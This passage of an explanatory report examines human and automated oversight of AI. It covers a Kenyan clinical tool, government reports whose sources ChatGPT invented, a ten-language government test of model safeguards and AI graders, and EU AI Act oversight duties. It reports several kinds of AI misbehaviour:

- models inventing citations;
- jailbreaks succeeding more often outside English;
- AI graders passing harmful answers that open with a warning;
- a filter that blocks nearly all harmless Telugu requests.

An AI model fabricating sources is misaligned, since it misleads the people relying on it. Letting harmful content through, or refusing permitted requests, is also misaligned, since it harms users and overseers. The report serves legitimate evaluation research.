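Somebody also has to adapt the tool to local conditions. In the earlier version, the model interpreted "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It flagged an oxygen level of 95 percent as abnormal, although that can be normal at Nairobi's altitude, and sometimes recommended tests the clinics did not have. Mistakes like these made officers trust the tool less, which may be one reason they ignored good advice. Models newer than GPT-4o probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they would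 still need current information about which drugs have run out.

Penda's managers could inspect more than 8,000 model responses a day and compare them with the final notes. A clinic without such logs might never learn that its staff were ignoring red alerts or following unsafe ones. Outside supervision may not fill this gap. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so monitoring depended largely on Penda's own efforts and the researchers' rules.

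These limits matter because similar tools are about to spread. *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) describes Horizon1000, which aims to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. The Gates Foundation is committing at least $1 billion over two years to AI for health workers, farmers and teachers, according to *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026). Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said that AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

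*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda et al., 2026) found that LLMs answered health workers' questions better than clinicians did, even in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. The models' medical knowledge is therefore probably not the main obstacle. A good answer helps a patient only if a health worker sees it, believes it and has the means to act on it.

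Horizon1000 could test how much of Penda's support a clinic needs. It could introduce the software in stages and choose at random which clinics also get coaching and regular feedback. Researchers could re-examine a sample of patients rather than judge care from the notes alone. Mateen says a trial would need 139,000 patients, which is only 139 per clinic across 1,000 clinics, although randomising whole clinics would raise the number somewhat. Such a trial would also include poorly equipped clinics, which Penda's results don't cover, and so would inform any decision to withhold a useful tool from them.

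## Government reports with invented sources in Norway and Australia

In 2025 a Norwegian municipality and an Australian federal department each published a report citing nonexistent research. The municipality was short of money and staff, while the department had paid Deloitte, one of the world's largest consulting firms, to do the work. If a lack of capacity were the main cause of such errors, the Australian report should have been much less likely to contain them.

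### How Tromsø's school proposal got its sources

Tromsø, a city in the far north of Norway, had about 77,000 inhabitants and 42 schools at the time of an inspection report by Statsforvalteren, the state's county governor. According to *Skolen min* (Giske, Skog and colleagues, 2026), the local newspaper iTromsø's account of its own reporting, by late 2024 the city had to cut several hundred million kroner to avoid state administration. On 18 February 2025 the municipality opened a public consultation on closing eight schools. It published the evidence in a background document, *Kunnskapsgrunnlag* (Tromsø kommune, 2025).

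The municipality later hired the consulting firm PwC to find out what had gone wrong. PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025) explains that staff used ChatGPT, mostly through private accounts, to summarise an existing text about school size and then asked it for sources. Seven of the books and studies it supplied do not exist. Because the text was written before the sources were requested, nobody had read the works that were supposed to support it.

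Some of the invented sources were attributed to real researchers. Thomas Nordahl, credited with a 2018 book on quality in schools, told the newspaper VG that he never wrote it. According to the press report with his comments, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, only seven of the 18 listed sources were traceable, a worse count than PwC's. Both counts may be right, since a source that a journalist cannot trace may still exist.

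It is less clear how much of the text ChatGPT wrote. Giske and colleagues, who obtained several hundred pages of chat logs, write that the municipality used ChatGPT to generate the whole report. But elsewhere they call the report partly AI-generated, which is probably right, because they also found many pages copied from older reports. In the logs, the project leader tells ChatGPT not to check the text and sources.

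### Who could have stopped it in Tromsø

| Reviewers, in order | What they did | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| The three-person working group | Checked their own text, and began checking the reference list but did not finish | Time, and training in AI |
| The wider project group | Read as much as they saw fit | A clear duty to check, and authority to make others act on doubts |
| Senior managers and the political secretariat | Skimmed the documents, in most cases between a Friday and the following Monday | Time and detailed knowledge of the research |
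| Readers in the public consultation | University staff looked up the references | Nothing essential |

The working group had lost an experienced school adviser in September 2024, during a hiring freeze, and then lost two days when the municipality brought the deadline forward. In its AI policy, the municipality told staff to always check AI text, but it had not trained them. The project's list of 21 risks did not include AI.

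The organisation had the tools to catch the error, since a library catalogue would have shown that the books did not exist. PwC found that a comment in the working draft had asked whether AI had generated the sources, but the organisation still published them. According to PwC, nobody followed up partly because no one person was responsible for quality.

Staff who train teachers at the University of Tromsø found the invented sources when they checked the references while writing a formal response to the consultation. They told the media. The municipality learned of the problem on 27 March, 37 days after publication, and it stopped the consultation and withdrew the proposal. Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* reports that the head of education, Kari Henriksen, left her post. The municipal director left in the autumn, but by then he faced new whistleblower complaints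 and a controversy over nearly 300 possibly unlawful contracts, so the AI errors were at most part of the reason.

The council had not yet voted on the proposal, so no decision relied on the invented sources. PwC also concludes that the sources made no difference to the proposal itself. They appeared in a chapter on school size and quality, and the council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer, larger schools.

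That is a reasonable argument about the general direction, but it does not explain the choice of those eight schools. PwC says it is unclear what decided the proposed structure, and it did not independently verify what the staff told it. iTromsø later reported in a headline, based on the chat logs, that somebody had asked ChatGPT which schools could be closed. The answer may have had no influence, but PwC's reasoning about the 2021 decision cannot show whether it did.

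### Deloitte's report for the employment department

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) oversees a partly automated system that penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. The department hired Deloitte in December 2024 to check whether the system worked as intended. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025.

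Files that DEWR (2025) released under freedom of information law show that Deloitte cited two nonexistent books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one in six footnotes and the other in one. Another footnote cited a nonexistent article attributed to Carolyn Adams. Deloitte also quoted a judge in *Amato*, a 2019 case about welfare debts, from two paragraphs that the court's order does not contain, and gave the case the citation of an unrelated migration case.

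Deloitte's own staff had the first chance to catch the invented sources. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". DEWR's staff, who had the next chance, sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems on 1 July, nine of them broken links. Someone had evidently checked the links in the footnotes, but the invented books and article had none. DEWR had given itself until the end of the next day for further comments.

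Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors after publication and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). A journalist asked DEWR the first questions on 22 August. Deloitte proposed telling the press that it stood by its work and that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources".

DEWR had allowed Deloitte to use AI to analyse computer code. A letter in a second file from DEWR (2025) shows that Deloitte had also used it to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte disclosed this to the finance department on 2 September and accepted that this use had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, replied that nobody had told her department that AI was the cause, and demanded the final instalment of A$97,587 back. Deloitte refunded it, a little over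 a fifth of the contract's value.

Deloitte's corrections may also be unreliable. In its first list, Deloitte replaced Crawford's nonexistent book in all six footnotes with one real chapter she co-wrote, although the original footnotes had cited several different passages. It replaced Adams's article on the social security system with one about the office of the information commissioner. The new sources exist, but Deloitte seems to have looked for sources to fit finished sentences, as the staff in Tromsø had asked ChatGPT to do. The revised report, published in October, dropped more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte AI report* (2025).

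Rudge argues in PQ Magazine's *AI errors 'star' in Deloitte report* that nobody can trust recommendations built on such a method. Deloitte maintains that its findings are unaffected, and a July 2025 briefing released by DEWR (2025) gives it some independent support. In the briefing, officials noted that a draft report by the national ombudsman shared themes with Deloitte's review, including the system's poor fit with the law it was meant to apply. The main conclusions may well be sound, but a reader of the original report could not have used its legal references to check them.

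### Incentives and trust in a supplier

Incentives explain Deloitte's failure better than a shortage of time or money, which is not a plausible cause. The report had 141 footnotes, and looking up every one at ten minutes each would have taken about 24 hours, or three working days, on a A$440,000 contract. Checking footnotes is dull work that a client seldom notices, and skipping it has no consequences unless somebody outside finds a mistake. This explanation is an inference, because Deloitte has not published an account of who decided what.

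DEWR's failure looks more like a result of trusting its supplier. It had commissioned an independent review so that it could rely on someone else's assurance, and checking every source itself would have meant paying for the same work twice. This is sensible if the supplier checks the sources, but otherwise each side relies on a check that never happened.

The best evidence that DEWR could have found the errors is a check of the report's sources in the department's files. It was made footnote by footnote, after the journalist's questions and Deloitte's first corrections. The unnamed checker marked about ten further works as impossible to find. The journalist's questions had given DEWR a reason to check and a clue about where to look, but the check went well beyond the sources the journalist had named.

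One argument for the capacity explanation is that DEWR did not know AI had completed the citations. That probably mattered, since a warning would have given its staff a reason to check, but they could have searched for a cited book without knowing who or what wrote the footnote. DEWR's secretary, Natalie James, also told the ombudsman in July that governance and assurance processes were "immature, fragmented". She was describing the penalty system, however, so her admission is weak evidence of how well her staff could read a consultant's report.

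Incentives therefore seem the better explanation in Australia. Capacity explains more in Tromsø, but not everything, because looking up seven titles would have taken perhaps an hour and somebody had already raised the right question. In Digi.no's *Inga Strümke mener folk bruker kunstig intelligens feil*, the AI researcher Inga Strümke blames human laziness for such misuse. That is a bit harsh on an overloaded working group, though it fits an instruction to ChatGPT not to check the sources. She also points out that AI creates extra work because people have to check all the text it writes. A municipality that adopts AI to save time may not have planned for that work.

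Training and a later deadline would probably have helped Tromsø, but would do little for a firm that already has trained staff and chooses its own checks. A government could instead look up a random sample of footnotes before paying the final instalment. Eight of the 141 footnotes in Deloitte's report cited Crawford's two nonexistent books or Adams's nonexistent article. A sample of 20 would have included at least one of the eight about 72 percent of the time, and a sample of 40 about 94 percent of the time. Either sample would take less than a day to check. Suppliers who knew about the sampling in advance would also have a reason to check their footnotes first.

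### Outside readers as the last check

The Tromsø and Deloitte errors came to light because specialists read the reports closely and journalists forced the institutions to respond. The specialists seem to have been harder to replace than the journalists. iTromsø had made the school plan its main investigation for early 2025. It built an AI tool to search thousands of pages of municipal documents and sent reporters to all nine public meetings, where parents and staff complained that the evidence was thin. The journalists also noticed the report's smooth, repetitive prose, but they only learned of the invented sources when the university staff tipped them off.

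The newspaper's journalists searched library databases and the national research register, and phoned researchers named in the report. The university staff probably would not have had time for this. When the municipality refused to release the chat logs, iTromsø, its rival Nordlys and the public broadcaster NRK complained. After several months, the county governor decided that Norway's freedom of information law covers such logs. Reporters elsewhere in the country can now use that decision to find out how officials have used chatbots.

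Tromsø's internal review was weak, but the city has several competing newsrooms and a university that trains teachers, a combination few places of its size have. A village whose council uses ChatGPT to justify closing its only school may have neither. Parents would have a strong motive to read the report, but they might not recognise the names in the reference list or know that a chatbot can invent a book. Many local newspapers have closed in recent decades, so more councils probably face little outside scrutiny. Known cases will tend to come from places that outsiders watch closely, which is another form of detection bias.

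Researchers could randomly sample municipal reports from places with and without a local newspaper and look up every source. They could then compare the rates of invented sources to see whether poorly watched councils make more of these errors. They could also check what share of the invented sources somebody had already exposed, to see how much outside readers help catch them.

Governments can also make outside checking easier by linking to every source, which would let a parent with no library access test a reference list in an evening. Checking is more useful before a decision is made. Tromsø published its evidence before the council voted, so the university staff could still prevent a decision based on it, whereas Rudge first saw Deloitte's report when it was final and the department had paid for it. Publicity from one case can also reach other councils. In February 2026, Haram, another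 Norwegian municipality, used Tromsø in a briefing for its councillors as an example of how badly AI can go wrong (Haram kommune, 2026).

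## A joint government test of AI safeguards in ten languages

The university staff who exposed Tromsø's school report had to know both the subject and Norwegian. When an AI model answers in Telugu or Kiswahili, fewer of the people and tools that normally check AI models can assess the answer. The model may also make more mistakes, because LLMs learn mostly from English text. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) notes that English sources made up over 92 percent of the training text of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

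Researchers call a language low-resource if it has little digital text and few software tools, however many people speak it. Telugu, from southern India, is the 18th most spoken language in the world and still counts as low-resource.

The shortage of text also weakens the checks. Developers test models on thousands of prompts and often have another LLM grade the answers, because people cannot read them all. The grader may understand Telugu no better than the model it grades. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes that AI grading is especially tempting in low-resource languages, where expert reviewers are scarce, but may be less reliable there.

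### How the governments ran the test

In 2025 a network of government AI safety institutes published the results of a test of both the models and the grader. Singapore led the test, joined by Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. The full report later appeared as a paper by Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

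The institutes tested two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts: 251 on jailbreaking (attempts to make a model ignore its rules), 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, mostly by correcting machine translations or translating by hand.

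A third LLM graded every answer. Speakers of each language then judged whether the answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether the model had refused the request. If they disagreed with the grader, their verdict counted and they recorded the reason.

### Results by language and type of harm

The human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but the results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of those in English.

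The gap was widest for jailbreaking, the weakest category in every language. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts. Japan's institute found that jailbreak attempts against one model succeeded 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English. Intellectual property protections were the strongest in most languages. Privacy protections were weaker in English than in several other languages, and the difference between English and the best language was about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other.

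An average can hide such differences. The average scores for French and English were only about one point apart, but the models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points better in English on jailbreaking.

In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in some categories. A Kenyan institution might therefore gain more from choosing the right model than from waiting for all models to improve. But the report anonymizes the scores, so institutions can't use them to choose a model.

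An acceptable answer also did not always mean that a safeguard had worked. Many Telugu answers counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. One model answered more than 75 percent of the Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu results mostly measure how safe its English answers are. Those answers are of no use to a Telugu speaker who reads no English. The Canadian team, which reviewed Telugu, thought that a model that had not been rigorously tested in the language should usually say that it does not understand, but the models hardly ever did.

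### What the AI grader missed

| Language | Answers on which the grader and human reviewers disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less each |

These figures don't closely follow the amount of training text. Japanese had the worst result despite having plenty of it, while Kiswahili did well with little. But the prompts were not the same in every language. The Canadian team translated no jailbreaking prompts into Cantonese or Farsi, and those prompts caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages. Including them would probably have raised the Cantonese and Farsi figures.

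A low disagreement rate can also be misleading, because most answers are acceptable and easy to grade. Japan's institute published a full breakdown for one collection's 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property.

| Japanese answers to 400 prompts | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, according to human reviewers | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable answers that the grader passed | 40 (49%) | 19 (63%) |
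| Acceptable answers that the grader failed | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement about acceptability | 10.0% | 4.8% |

For the second model, the grader disagreed with people on fewer than one answer in twenty but missed nearly two thirds of the failures. The disagreement rate of 5 percent or less for Kiswahili is therefore weak evidence that the grader could find unsafe answers in that language. The detection rate would be much better evidence, but the report gives enough detail to calculate it only for Japanese.

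Across all languages, disagreements arose most often over answers that opened with a warning and then provided harmful content. The grader often passed these answers because of the warning. The Canadian reviewer of Farsi found 21 cases in which the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not, mostly because of an unsafe detail in an otherwise safe answer. The grader had passed these answers. Kenyan reviewers found that it also made the opposite mistake, marking some safe Kiswahili answers as unsafe.

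With a lenient grader, detection bias can make the language with the most failures look the safest. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 percent of English prompts and the grader catches 90 percent of those answers, so the reported failure rate is 9 percent. If the model fails on 20 percent of prompts in another language and the grader catches 40 percent of those failures, the reported rate is 8 percent. A developer who saw only the two reported rates would have no reason to hire a reviewer for the second language.

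*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' first summary of the joint test, says that the automated results looked fairly comparable across languages. Human reviewers then found discrepancies, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi.

The network next tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, in nine languages. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that one grader disagreed with people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the graders were usually too lenient. These results fit the expected pattern better than those of the first test did, though each language had only 156 tasks per agent.

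### Other evidence on AI graders

Later studies also found that an AI grader's verdict can depend on the language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models in 25 languages. Agreement across languages averaged about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Zhou, Resck and colleagues, in *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*, found that graders' scores are systematically biased by language, so a single pass mark can lead to very different acceptance rates across languages.

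Graders' consistency between languages also varies with the type of content. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six graders assess the same answers in English and five other languages, including Telugu and Farsi. When judging safety, four of the six scored at least 0.75 for consistency between languages on violence and crime, but none scored above 0.58 on automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. Verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, which had also written the answers, matched 100 percent of the time on this second group, evidently because it gave every answer the same verdict. Offices and clinics are much more likely to use an LLM for advice than for anything violent, so the graders seem weakest on the kind of content these institutions need checked.

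*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result. People agreed with an AI grader on over 92 percent of 1,280 samples, averaged over ten languages. However, the Japanese figures show that a grader can reach 90 percent agreement and still miss half of the failures.

Models may not always be less safe in low-resource languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 versions and settings of commercial models in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English. This is good evidence against assuming that English is the safest language. But the study covered 1.9 million responses, so it presumably relied on automated grading, and a grader that missed failures in low-resource languages could produce the same result.

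### Medical accuracy

Medical exam questions have fixed answers, so marking them doesn't require an AI grader. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether one medical statement follows from another. It compared results in Thai, Swahili (also called Kiswahili) and Zulu with results in six languages that have plenty of text available, including English.

The five proprietary models were the most accurate overall and lost only 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points in the three lower-resource languages. That agrees with the Rwandan study in which LLMs answered health workers' questions better than clinicians did, even in Kinyarwanda. But Qwen3-32B-thinking, the best of the other models, lost 21.7 points. A clinic that runs a free model on its own computers, to save money or keep patient records private, could therefore see a much larger drop in accuracy in these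 languages than one that pays for a leading model.

Multiple-choice exam questions probably understate the problem in practice. When a patient describes chest pain in Zulu, the model has to answer without four options to choose from, and the nurse who reads the reply has no answer key to check it against.

### Limits of the joint test

The reviewers may have agreed with the grader too readily. Japan's institute notes that reviewers could see the grader's verdicts while they worked, and they had to explain themselves only when they disagreed. Automation bias could therefore have lowered the disagreement rates. It might also explain why the Japanese reviewers never overruled the grader when it failed an answer. For the test of agents, the institutes kept the grader's verdicts off the main review sheet. Disagreement was higher in that test, but the tasks were also harder to judge.

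Several languages had very few reviewers, and Telugu and Farsi had only one each. South Korea had four, who often disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their own minds. Disagreement between reviewers cannot appear when there is only one, so the Telugu and Farsi results may look more certain than they are.

Translation sometimes changed what the test measured. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", so reviewers who accepted the Malay answer were judging a milder request. Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation* describes a study by the AI companies Cohere and Google that recommends writing prompts in the target language wherever possible. Such prompts would also cover harms that have no English equivalent, but they would no longer match across languages, which would make comparisons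 harder.

Both models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The results from *HealMed* suggest that the best models now perform much more evenly across languages, at least on medical questions. The findings about graders are probably less outdated, since the six that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested include newer models and were still inconsistent. Current flagship models might do better, but a developer would need people who speak the language to find out.

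### Checking the grader

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, recommends validating AI graders separately for each language and reporting results by language instead of as a single score. The brief deals with weapons and cyberattacks, but its advice applies equally to everyday uses. It also notes that most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 of the more than 7,000 languages in the world.

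As a first check, a speaker of the language could read a random sample of the answers that the grader passed, which would include any failures it missed. In the Japanese data, a sample of 50 passed answers would have included at least one unacceptable answer more than 99 percent of the time for the first model and about 93 percent of the time for the second. Reading the sample would take one person perhaps a day. It would show that the automated score was too favorable, though it would not measure the detection rate precisely.

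The Canadian team tried a small safety filter on the Telugu prompts from the agent test, and it flagged 99 percent of the fraud prompts and 96.5 percent of the sensitive-information prompts as harmful. But 50 of the 79 sensitive-information tasks began with a harmless request from the user, so the filter must have flagged nearly all of those too. Adding it would protect Telugu speakers from unsafe answers mainly by blocking nearly all their requests, which makes it less promising than its flag rates suggest.

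## The European Union's rule on human oversight

Reviewers of AI need time, training and authority, and the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, tries to settle who must supply them. For uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits, the developer (the "provider" in the Act) must build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must assign people who are able to oversee it.

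This division makes sense because only the software company can redesign its product, while staffing is up to the town hall that uses it. It works less well when the deployer has nobody suitable to oversee the system. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 or later.

### Duties of the developer and the deployer

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets out the developer's duties. The system must let overseers understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The developer can build these safeguards into the software or specify steps for the deployer to carry out.

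Awareness of automation bias is probably the least useful of these. Physicians in the Pakistani trial did not reliably catch errors even after a 20-hour course, and a warning on a screen is unlikely to work better.

Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so one reviewer is enough for a benefits system. For these biometric systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for police and border control.

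The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them. The deployer decides how to organise its staff and money to do this.

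The European Commission's *Article 9* connects the two sets of duties. When developers reduce a system's risks, they must give "due consideration" to the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer, and to the likely context of use. They must also provide information and, where appropriate, training. A developer therefore can't design a system for a well-staffed ministry and sell it to villages without considering the difference. But the standard is loose, and a developer might decide that a longer manual satisfies it.

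A separate duty on AI literacy already applies to every deployer, whether or not its system is high-risk. The Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, requires them only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. According to the amendment's preamble, a strict duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden especially on smaller ones. In return, the Commission and national governments must help organisations comply, for instance with practical examples. The new duty is easier for a small council to meet, but a short online course might well satisfy it, so staff have a weaker case for asking for more training.

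### A town with one caseworker

Suppose a town of 8,000 people has one caseworker and buys a system that scores applications for benefits. The caseworker sees each score and decides whether to approve the application. The Act lists deciding who is eligible for benefits as a high-risk use, as Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 Deployer Obligations* notes. Once the high-risk rules apply, the developer and the town will have the following duties to the caseworker.

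| What the caseworker needs | The developer's duty | The town's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Explain the system's limits, and train users where appropriate | Assign somebody with the necessary competence and training |
| Tools | Build in ways to override and stop the system | Use the system as instructed |
| Information | Make scores interpretable and state how accurate they are | Make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
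| Authority | Make it possible to disregard a score | Give the overseer the power to do so |
| Time | None stated | "Necessary support", which may or may not include time |

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions time for oversight. A town could train its caseworker well, leave the caseload so high that each application gets two minutes, and still argue that it had complied.

The software's settings also affect how much time the caseworker needs. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) used eight configurations of GPT-4o to assign topics to 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers, then applied a hypothetical rule that sent an answer to a person if the model's probability score was below 0.99. Each configuration agreed with human coders on 68 to 70 percent of the questions, but the share of answers sent for review ranged from 0.9 to 41 percent.

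If the town received 1,000 applications a year and its system behaved like this, the caseworker would have to review 9 of them under one configuration and 410 under another. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take 3 hours a year under the first and 137 under the second. A busy caseworker would prefer the first, but in Yorke's experiment nearly a third of the answers that this configuration let through disagreed with the human coders. The score may have been a poor measure of confidence in that configuration, because the software could have read it before the model had reached its answer. The town would be unlikely to notice this fault.

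artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* requires public bodies such as the town to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The town must describe in the assessment how it will carry out human oversight, and send the results to the national regulator. It must also register its use of the system and may not use one that is missing from the EU's database.

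A town that builds its own tool on a general-purpose model may owe both sets of duties. Yorke points out that a public authority can count as the provider if it puts a system into service under its own name. This could surprise a council that expected a home-made tool to be simpler than a commercial one.

### If the town has no competent overseer

Article 26 makes no exception for small deployers, so a town that cannot assign a competent overseer cannot lawfully use the system. But the article does not require the overseer to be the town's own employee, so several towns could presumably share one.

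A town in this position may simply name the caseworker who already uses the system to oversee it. The caseworker would then be checking decisions made with the system's help, and nobody would check them during holidays. No outside body has to approve the arrangement first. Developers of benefits systems can also assess for themselves whether their products meet the Act's requirements.

The duty to suspend a system would not reliably stop this either. It applies when the deployer has reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed. A town with an incompetent overseer might never discover such a reason and keep using the system, because nobody there could tell that it was making mistakes.

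Applicants may also catch the problem, because they can demand an explanation of a decision and complain to the regulator, which could then find that the town had broken Article 26. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the maximum fine for most breaches as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. But each country decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so the town might pay little or nothing. This safeguard also depends on an applicant suspecting an error and having the energy to pursue it, and people waiting for benefits often have more urgent worries.

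### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties were due to apply to benefits systems from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the amendment postponed them by 16 months.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy, in its weaker form | July 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as benefits screening | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
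| High-risk duties for older systems used by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Keeping the original date would therefore have raised costs by more than lawmakers thought justified. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write the standards, and they missed their August 2025 deadline. Developers who follow those standards can presume that they comply with the Act. Without them, many developers would have had to guess what was enough to comply.

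These reasons justify a delay for developers better than for deployers. Even without a European standard, a town can tell that its caseworker has no training or spare time. But it needs the developer's instructions, and a developer can hardly write good ones before it knows what the rules require of its product.

The last row of the table may matter most to the town. If a developer first sells a system before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the high-risk duties do not apply to public authorities' use of it until August 2030. The relevant date is the developer's first sale of that model, so the delay would still cover a town that bought its copy in 2029. Data protection law would apply throughout. But the towns with the least money are probably the most likely to keep an old system, and their caseworkers would then be the last to gain the right to training and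 support.

The European Parliament's research service warned in a briefing that simplifying the Act could upset the compromise lawmakers reached in the original negotiations (EPRS, 2026).

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks rules of this kind can do harm even when organisations obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to do the oversight that the policies require. Because the policies rely on that oversight anyway, they make faulty or controversial tools look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, while the vendor avoids blame for a bad product.

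In the invented town, councillors worried about a benefits algorithm might reject it if it ran alone but approve it if a caseworker checked every score. If the caseworker then accepts almost every score, the rule has helped bring in a tool that the council would otherwise have refused, and applicants are less safe than they would have been without the rule and the tool.

The Kano and Pakistan trials largely support Green's first point. But "unable" is too strong as a general claim, because some reviewers, such as the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, caught a useful share of errors. Whether oversight legitimises a bad tool therefore depends on how well the particular reviewer catches errors, which somebody has to measure.

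Green proposes a remedy called institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show with evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

The Act's impact assessment resembles the first of these steps, but the town only has to describe its oversight, not prove that it works. The Act also doesn't require public approval. National governments could add both requirements. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that the duty on public bodies is a minimum that member states may exceed, whereas the duties on developers are the same across the EU.

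But Green's remedy also requires capacity. The town could plant 20 errors in old applications and see how many the caseworker finds. If the caseworker found 10, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 72 percent, a range too wide to be of much use. A developer could run the same test with caseworkers in fifty towns and estimate the average detection rate much more precisely. It seems fairer to ask this of the developer, who profits from every sale. A strict version of the remedy could also keep useful tools out of places that need them. Weakly staffed clinics often gain the most from good AI advice, and the same may be true of a caseworker who overlooks people's entitlements.

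### Oversight that exists only on paper

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) questions the assumption in American policy that having a person review the output keeps government accountable. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) describe how reviewers can gradually stop questioning a system, because each good answer leads them to rely on it a little more, whether or not they have new grounds for trust. Serious failures may be too rare to correct this. They suggest making reviewers justify important decisions in their own words, which would at least give the town a record of whether its caseworker had thought about the case. Writing these justifications would take time, however, and a rushed caseworker could paste in the same sentence every time.

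Naito is more pessimistic about hiring. If review work grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the staff gives them only 2.6 more years before they fall behind. But that argument concerns institutions such as patent offices, where anyone can submit any number of applications. A town of 8,000 people has only so many possible claimants. AI may help them write longer applications and more appeals, but one or two extra staff could plausibly keep up.

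Some uses of AI also fall outside the Act's high-risk duties. Yorke points out that several of the protections apply to particular decisions or uses, and do not specify how to check AI-produced evidence that only informs a decision. These protections would probably not cover a council report like Tromsø's.

### Who supplies the capacity

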